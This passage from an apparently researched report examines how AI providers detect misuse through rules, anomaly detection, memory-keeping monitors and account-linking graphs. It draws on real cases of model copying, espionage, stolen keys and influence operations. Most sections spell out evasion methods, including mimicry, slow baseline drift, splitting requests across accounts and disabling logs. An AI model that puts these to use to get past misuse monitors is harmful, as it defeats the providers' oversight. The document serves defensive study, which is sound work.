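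A longer window can catch the slower version. At 450 requests a day, one account sends 40,500 in 90 days, while the median account sends about 3,600. The provider only has to store one total per account per day, or 900,000 numbers for the whole platform, which takes little memory. The main drawback is that honest customers with heavy use also stand out over 90 days. Providers can also keep their exact limits secret, although this makes it harder to explain a ban to the customer.

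Rules that join logs depend on those logs being complete, and Encore's results show how much a single missing field can matter. For 19 of the 45 flaws, the published exploit code contained distinctive text that a rule could look for. Seven of these flaws had logs that included the full content of web requests, and such rules found attacks on all seven. The other 12 had public logs that recorded only the first line of each request, and such rules found an attack on only one.

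An attacker may benefit from such a gap without doing anything, since many AI logs omit arguments and text by default. Defenders can compare records that should agree. For example, the tokens billed to an account should roughly match those in its request log, after allowing for differences in how each counts cached text. A large discrepancy would suggest that some requests took a route the log doesn't cover.

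### Imitating normal behaviour

Anomaly detection works only if misuse differs from normal use in something the detector measures. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed how an attacker can avoid such a difference. They studied detectors that monitor a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file). A typical detector records the short sequences of calls that occur in normal operation and treats any new sequence as suspicious.

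An attacker who has taken over the program can look for a series of calls that includes the harmful ones but still passes as normal. Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack, and they modified an existing attack so that a real detector, pH, didn't detect it. They also observed that nearly all such detectors didn't check the arguments of a call, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the file that stores passwords.

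Attackers can also evade detectors for AI agents by imitating normal use if the logs contain only the names of tools. They still have to carry out the harmful act, which may leave a trace in the arguments passed to the tools, so logging those arguments is one of the more useful defences against imitation.

To imitate normal behaviour, an attacker has to know roughly what the detector accepts. Wagner and Soto thought this would be easy to find out, because the detector's design would become known and the same program behaves similarly on different machines. On an AI platform, how easy it is depends on whom the attacker imitates. A thief with a firm's API key may not know when the firm usually sends requests or how long its prompts are, unless he also gets access to its usage records. An operator with his own accounts only has to resemble one of the many kinds of ordinary customer.

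Imitating normal customers can require many more accounts when an operator needs to send a lot of requests. On the invented platform, the operator would need 135 accounts instead of six to send 5,400 requests a day if he wanted each account to look like the median customer. A narrower definition of normal makes evasion harder, but it also produces more false alarms when honest customers change their habits.

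### Slow changes and new accounts

Many anomaly detectors update their baselines so that they don't keep flagging customers whose needs have changed. These detectors can miss misuse that grows slowly enough for the baseline to adapt. Suppose a thief uses the small firm's key, and total traffic on the key grows by 2 percent a day from 40 requests a day. After 90 days, it is about six times as high. A detector that compares each day with the previous 30 will show traffic only about 34 percent above average, whereas one that has kept the original baseline will show the full sixfold increase.

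This caution slows the thief down. He gets about 6,500 requests of his own in those 90 days, which he could have sent in a week by using the key up to the platform's daily limit. The firm's bill also rises sixfold, so its owner may notice before the provider does. Keeping an old baseline alongside the current one is a simple defence, but it will also flag a firm whose product has become popular. The provider could ask any flagged firm whether it expected the growth.

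An account that is abnormal from its first day violates a different assumption: that the history a detector learns from is mostly honest. As with A1 to A6, this is easy for an attacker, and it can be spotted by comparing the account with other new accounts. CrowdStrike's leniency towards users with a short history is fair to honest newcomers but also helps dishonest ones. Providers can reduce the damage by giving new customers low usage limits and raising them as the customers build up a history.

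Misuse in the training data can also weaken detectors that learn from labelled examples. Uetz and colleagues added between 10 and 30 percent of their evasions to the supposedly harmless data used to train AMIDES. It then caught fewer of the remaining evasions, though it still caught many without false alarms. They recommend checking the training data by hand for misuse. This would be much harder for a provider that has thousands of customers and may have no right to read some of their conversations.

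### Monitors with a memory

A monitor that keeps a record of each user depends on retaining the important messages and on those messages all belonging to one identity. Dilution and repeated messages can make it lose important messages, as some of the tests of content monitors showed. Splitting the work over several accounts spreads the messages over several records.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested three stateful defences for image classifiers and one for a malware classifier. Attacks that adapted to the defences' rejections raised the success rate from near zero to almost 100 percent on several datasets. These defences look for queries that are too similar to earlier ones, which is a different task from recognising the pieces of a harmful project. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled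 Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add that such defences face a built-in trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms on honest users.

AI providers also reveal something about their detectors whenever they block a request or ban an account. They could wait and ban a group of accounts together, so that the operator can't tell which action led to the ban. Waiting is reasonable if the accounts are slowly copying answers, but not if someone is using the model to break into a network. An operator has to lose accounts to learn from bans, and each replacement gives the provider another sign-up and payment to examine.

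### Whether a second detector closes the gaps

A second detector can catch an operator who has learned to evade the first, but this depends partly on how the provider combines them. If the provider investigates an alert from either detector, the second may still catch the operator. If it acts only when both raise an alert, the operator needs to evade only one to avoid being investigated.

Requiring two signals therefore reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier, while accepting either signal does the opposite. With two independent detectors that each have Magnet's false-positive rate, a platform with a million accounts would flag about 70,000 honest ones if it accepted either signal and about 1,300 if it required both. A provider could compromise by responding to a single alert with a mild measure, such as a lower request limit, and requiring a second alert before a ban.

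It also depends on what the operator does:

| Pattern | Written rules | Anomaly detection | What may still expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording requests | Rules about wording fail | Measures of volume and timing still work | Links between accounts |
| Sending less from each account | Rules about volume fail | Each account looks more normal | Long-term totals, links between accounts |
| Imitating ordinary customers | Rules about required acts still work | Fails on the features imitated | Arguments and text |
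| Starting abnormally on a new account | Rules for new accounts still work | The account's own baseline fails | Comparison with other new accounts |
| Using a route that no log covers | Fail | Fails | Billing records |
| Splitting a project into a few ordinary questions | Mostly fail | Mostly fails | A record of what the user obtained |

Avoiding one kind of detector sometimes exposes an operator to the other. If he spreads his requests over more accounts to stay under a limit, more accounts may act at the same time, which methods like SynchroTrap are designed to detect. He can vary their schedules, but this takes effort and may mean renting more machines. An oddly written command that gets past a rule may also stand out because hardly anyone else writes it that way, but only to a detector that examines the text.

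Other changes help evade both rules and anomaly detection. Working slowly keeps an account under volume limits and makes it look more normal, but how much it hinders an operator depends on his goal. Slowing down is a serious obstacle for someone who needs 162,000 answers, so combining detectors should make bulk copying considerably harder. B1's owner needed only 40 requests and could spread them over several weeks with almost no disadvantage. Adding anomaly detection to rules would do little to stop him, and a content monitor would help only if it could connect all his sessions.

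None of the studies described here tested a combination of detection methods against people trying to evade it on an AI platform. CrowdStrike's trial showed that two methods can find mostly different cases, but it didn't measure what happens once abusers learn about both.

### What operators of AI misuse have done

Anthropic's published cases include some of these patterns. The French-speaking activist rotated among stolen keys, which was a form of imitation and also reduced the volume on each key. Resellers use several cloud platforms, so no single log holds all of their traffic. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used thousands of accounts, possibly to stay under the limits on each one, but the published figures don't show why the operators chose that number.

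Most of the evidence that people split harmful projects to avoid detection comes from laboratories. The job applicants with false identities were simply making the requests that a job application involves. The tests of dilution used artificial histories, and Wagner and Soto used an attack they had modified themselves. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran write that the Sigma evasions worked in a live company network, but Uetz and colleagues made them in a testbed and took only the harmless events from the company. None of the AI cases described here involves someone slowly shifting a baseline on purpose or rewording commands to get past a provider's rules.

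This is weak evidence that such evasion is rare, because providers can publish only the cases they have found, which exclude operators who evade every detector.

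## Whether the logs can tie many accounts to one operator

An operator who spreads work over many accounts can get past any detector that examines one account at a time. Providers respond by linking accounts, which means using shared details in the logs to work out which accounts the same person or group controls. They have done this for some very large campaigns but have published little about their methods or how often they link honest customers by mistake.

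### A graph of accounts

Investigators can treat the accounts as a graph, in which each account is a point and a line joins two accounts that share something, such as a payment card, device, network range, timing pattern or prompt template. The lines need different weights because a shared card is much stronger evidence than a network range that a whole university uses.

One way to set the weights is to compare how often a link occurs between accounts with the same controller and between unrelated accounts:

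```
weight of a link = log10( share of same-controller pairs that have it
                          / share of unrelated pairs that have it )

score of a pair  = sum of the weights of its links - 5
```

The 5 reflects how rare related accounts are. The invented platform has about 50 million pairs of accounts. Suppose 500 of those pairs have the same controller, including pairs owned by honest firms with several accounts. Before anyone looks at the links, the odds that a given pair is related are about 1 to 100,000, and the base-10 logarithm of 100,000 is 5. A pair that scores 0 has even odds of being related, and each additional point multiplies the odds by ten.

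The rates below are also invented:

| What two accounts share | Same-controller pairs | Unrelated pairs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.3 |
| Network range | 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 |
| Requests within a second of each other all day | 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 3.4 |
| Prompt template | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 |

Suppose a search of the full logs shows that A1 to A6 all use the same template and send their requests within a second of one another all day. Some pairs then score as follows:

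| Pair | Links | Score | Odds of one controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Card, timing, template | 6.4 | 2.5 million to 1 |
| A2 and A3 | Range, timing, template | 4.7 | 50,000 to 1 |
| A2 and A6 | Timing, template | 1.1 | 12.5 to 1 |
| A1 and A2, without timing or prompts | Card | 0.3 | 2 to 1 |
| A2 and A3, without timing or prompts | Range | −1.4 | 1 to 25 |

The provider can link pairs of accounts that score above a chosen threshold and treat connected accounts as a group, as SynchroTrap does. If it requires odds of at least 100 to 1, the group contains A1 to A5, with A1 joining through A2. To include A6, it has to accept odds of about 12 to 1. That figure is too high because it ignores missing links. A6 does not share A2's card or network range, and counting this lowers the odds to about 6 to 1.

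### Accounts that only look linked

The small firm with accounts F1 to F4 connects from one office. If its accounts also run the same batch at the same time each night, each pair scores 4.7, as A2 and A3 do. The score is correct, since one firm controls all four accounts. But common control isn't misuse, so someone still has to find out what the accounts are doing.

Shared offices can also create false links. Suppose two unrelated firms rent desks in the same building and use the same invoicing software, which sends prompts from a fixed template at midnight and through the day. They too would score 4.7, or odds of 50,000 to 1 that they are connected. Adding the weights causes this error because it treats the links as independent, when the software explains both the timing and the template. Leaving out the timing lowers the odds to 20 to 1, which still strongly favours a false link.

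A provider can reduce such errors by giving less weight to details that many customers share. A template that 2,000 honest customers use is almost no evidence of a link, and the same is true of a network address that 2,000 accounts use. If the provider linked every two accounts that shared an address, that one address would create almost 2 million pairs, and a single VPN could join much of the platform into one group.

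Resellers cause a different problem because many people may be using one account. Anthropic describes an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used the account for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic traced the account operator's logins to proxies (machines that pass on other people's traffic) that a banned group of accounts had also used. This was good evidence about the reseller but not about the customer who drafted the application. An investigator would have to compare individual sessions to tell the customers apart.

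Names in the prompts can mislead investigators too. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. One customer was an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who thought he was using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. An investigator who relied on the prompts alone might have blamed him for running a fraudulent account.

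### Links behind the copying campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges in total, fewer than A1 makes in a day. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted.

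Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three companies using network addresses, request metadata (details about a request other than its text) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic doesn't say which metadata it used, so outsiders can't judge how strong the matches were. Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which made it harder to see that the accounts belonged together.

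Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A sudden move by many accounts may be useful evidence that one operator runs them, but honest customers also try new models when they come out, so the provider would need to know how many honest customers switched that day.

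Anthropic's September 2026 report allows a comparison of how hard different operators worked each account:

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests or exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
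| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | Up to 860 |

The figure for Zhipu assumes that its accounts and its exchanges come from the same ten days. The average account in Moonshot's relay sent far fewer requests than the median customer on the invented platform, so a threshold of 500 requests a day would probably have caught few or none of them. Matching prompt templates may not have helped much either, because the requests came from Moonshot's real customers. The remaining evidence would be in sign-ups, payments, network addresses and timing.

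Alibaba's operators also tried to hide some of that evidence. Anthropic found that one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. These methods make links by card or address much less reliable, but they cost money and may leave other patterns, since few honest customers would combine all three.

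When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who linked accounts through their infrastructure could have attributed all of this traffic to the wrong company. Anthropic says it tries to identify the organisation behind a network before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time, although the operator can keep collecting answers while Anthropic investigates.

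### How the investigations began

Published reports seldom explain what first drew a provider's attention. The table covers the two copying cases, an espionage campaign, two influence operations and a case of stolen cloud keys:

| Case | First sign | What linked the activity | How long it ran | What found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by three companies, reported February 2026 | Not stated | Addresses, metadata, infrastructure; shared payments and timing for DeepSeek | Not stated | Not stated |
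| Moonshot's relay, reported September 2026 | Not stated | A proxy network; details not stated | At least 10 days | Not stated |
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | Sustained activity | Not stated | Start date not stated | A detector of unstated type, then investigators |
| Russian and Iranian influence operations, reported October 2026 | Unclear | Operators' work reports described much of the Russian activity | Iranian articles appeared over 15 months | Unclear |
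| Stolen cloud keys, reported September 2024 | Not stated | Use of stolen credentials | Several months of monitoring | Outside security researchers |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its operators claimed to be testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude did most of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

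According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This could mean that a rule counted repeated events, usage departed from a baseline, or a monitor kept information from earlier sessions. The case supports looking at activity over time, but it doesn't show which method to use. At its busiest, the group's software made several requests a second, which was too fast for a person but not unusual for a program.

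In the October 2026 cases, the operators' own writing was useful evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught.

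Such reports can connect activities that would otherwise seem unrelated. The Russians described impersonating an education authority in Peru and running a fake think tank whose local researchers didn't know who they worked for. Volume and timing would be poor ways to detect this kind of work, because an employee who writes an occasional progress report looks like any other office worker.

What an operator admits in a prompt may still be false. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for, and that OpenAI couldn't confirm all of their claims. Outsiders could check the evidence more easily in the Iranian case. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles by seven invented journalists, and a social media platform's transparency settings showed that accounts for at least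 one of them were based in Iran. OpenAI did not disclose how many ChatGPT accounts either operation used.

Some investigations start outside the provider's detectors. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says a lead from WhatsApp prompted its investigation of a group in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. WhatsApp can see messages to victims that an AI provider can't, so it may recognise a scam when the requests to ChatGPT look like ordinary writing or translation.

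In another case, Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to a much broader operation built around a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the accounts promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's models hadn't written the website's content, so OpenAI's logs alone would have shown only part of the operation.

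Anthropic reports that in May 2026 its biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus better at spreading and escaping the immune system. The block led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. People had to work out who was behind the platform and which accounts supported it.

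### One key with many users

Stolen keys reverse the linking problem because many people may share one account. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes attackers who used stolen AWS credentials to run models on Bedrock. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests over several months, about 61,000 of them within three hours on July 11, 2024. The usual level was hundreds per day. A simple count of requests should be enough to detect a jump that large.

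In a few of the requests Sysdig examined, a user described a university project and included names that placed him at a university in Russia. Sysdig believes he used a bot outside Russia that forwarded his prompts to the model. Most of the other prompts were for role-play. Treating the stolen account as a single user could therefore have grouped a student with many unrelated people.

Stolen keys can also give one attacker access to several providers. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys for models from multiple providers. He switched to these keys for further attacks and targeted about 30 AI companies in four days from the same infrastructure. Each provider's billing records would show the name of the company whose keys were stolen. The shared infrastructure and similar attack methods were better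 evidence that one operator was responsible.

### What published cases leave out

Providers' reports leave out some of the misuse they found, as well as the campaigns they missed. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts for which it had enough detail to study their techniques, so short or careful operations that left less evidence are probably underrepresented.

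Anthropic says it identified the 832 accounts through a combination of automated safeguards and human investigations. The cases show that the overall process sometimes works, but to judge how much each part contributed, we would also need to know how many accounts each method found alone and how many alerts investigators examined.

Anthropic's February report and its report on the espionage campaign also omit how many banned accounts belonged to honest customers. For illustration, if investigators had wrongly linked 1 percent of the 24,000 accounts in the February cases, 240 customers would have lost access. Providers could publish the number of bans they reversed, though this would miss honest customers who never appealed.

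Intent is sometimes unclear even when someone reads the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text, changing code or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. If an account is falsely linked to a known operator, such requests could look suspicious. The provider might then treat them as further evidence against the account, even though the suspicion came from the link.

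Outsiders can't check most attributions because the logs are private. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms and that Beijing rejected the claims. The advisory independently supports Anthropic's account only if the agencies had their own evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason to let an independent reviewer examine a sample of the logs, including logs from accounts that Anthropic considered banning but didn't.

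### Missing logs and short histories

Linking accounts depends on records that a provider or its customer may never have made. Bedrock doesn't log requests by default, and if a customer turns logging on, an attacker can turn it off. Sysdig saw attackers do this with a single command. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, still recorded calls to the models, including the time, network address and model, but not the prompts or answers.

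A defender could therefore still count the requests, compare their addresses, and write a rule that raises an alert when someone disables logging. But he could no longer look for shared templates or read what the attacker was doing. Rules might also need to cover more than one type of call. Attackers began using Converse, a new way to send requests to Bedrock, within 30 days of its launch, and a rule that looked only for the older InvokeModel calls would have missed them. These observations are from 2024, so defenders should check how the current service behaves.

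A provider can look back only as far as its logs go. Suppose it deletes all text after 30 days, and B1's owner obtains one piece of his project every three weeks. At most two of the four pieces will be in the logs at any time. A running inventory like Magnet's could still connect them if the provider is allowed to keep it longer than the text, though nobody could check the older entries against the deleted text.

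Metadata takes up less space and reveals less about a customer than full conversations, so a provider may be able to keep it for longer. The provider could also store a keyed hash of each card number, a code that lets it recognise the same card without keeping the number. This would help it notice when a banned operator returns with an old card, but not when someone gets a new virtual card for each account.

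Old records are useful because operators return. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operator regained access within days of Anthropic's bans and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes accounts linked to an influence operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. A provider that deleted everything about a closed case would have to identify such operators from scratch.

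### Contracts and privacy

Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers after processing them. These contracts can protect sensitive material such as medical records and trade secrets. They also make it harder to connect requests over time. A classifier can check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't read earlier ones.

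The platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service to hide content, according to Anthropic. Its developers used Claude outside that service to build the platform, which revealed what they were doing. A more careful operator might not have left such evidence. After the bans, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero-retention access.

Anthropic concludes that it needs some data retention and better information about customers and their institutions to provide advanced biological capabilities safely. The case makes this conclusion reasonable, but it doesn't mean that providers should keep everyone's conversations. A provider could require retention only for its riskiest services, or keep only requests that a classifier flags. Keeping only flagged requests protects the privacy of a larger number of honest users, but would lose the harmless-looking pieces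 of a split task.

Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests to a model affects privacy more directly than monitoring how a company trains one. Linking accounts reduces privacy further, even if nobody reads the prompts. A graph of payment cards, devices and working hours can reveal who works together, who has changed jobs, or which anonymous account belongs to a named person. Providers could limit these risks by letting investigators see only the links around a suspicious account and by recording every search.

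Checking customers' identities may reduce the need to rely on uncertain links between accounts. Anthropic can require verification from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail. Ansari points out that such checks are harder to apply to users of AI models than to companies that train them, because training involves a few large customers and long-running jobs, while model providers receive vast numbers of small requests, often from programs. Verification can also fail. One criminal group Anthropic investigated had automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces.

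### Campaigns that use several providers

An operator who splits accounts among providers leaves each provider with only part of the graph. Suppose A1 to A3 are on the invented platform and A4 to A6 are on another that uses the same linking rule. The first provider still finds its three accounts, because a card links A1 to A2 and a network range links A2 to A3. The second can link only A4 and A5, and two accounts are too few for the rule, so it misses all three.

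Some operators use different models for different jobs. Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that told users all its profiles were real people. Claude ran most of the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and an image model produced profile pictures. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but no single conversation showed how the apps charged users or that the apps had promised them real people. The image provider would have seen even less of the fraud.

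Other operators send a request to another provider when the first one blocks it. The platform in the chikungunya case forwarded sensitive prompts to a competitor's model. Anthropic's logs could show that it had refused a request, but not whether the user got an answer from the competitor's model. A monitor that tracks what each user has obtained would miss that answer unless the other provider shared its records.

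Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. An indicator might be a network address or a web domain that an operator controls. Another provider can search its own logs for it without receiving any conversations. This works best if the operator reuses the same infrastructure and the other provider searches before the operator replaces it.

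Shared indicators can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links an honest company to a campaign, the company could lose access to several services at once and have no single place to appeal. A provider that receives an indicator should therefore look for evidence in its own logs before banning anyone.
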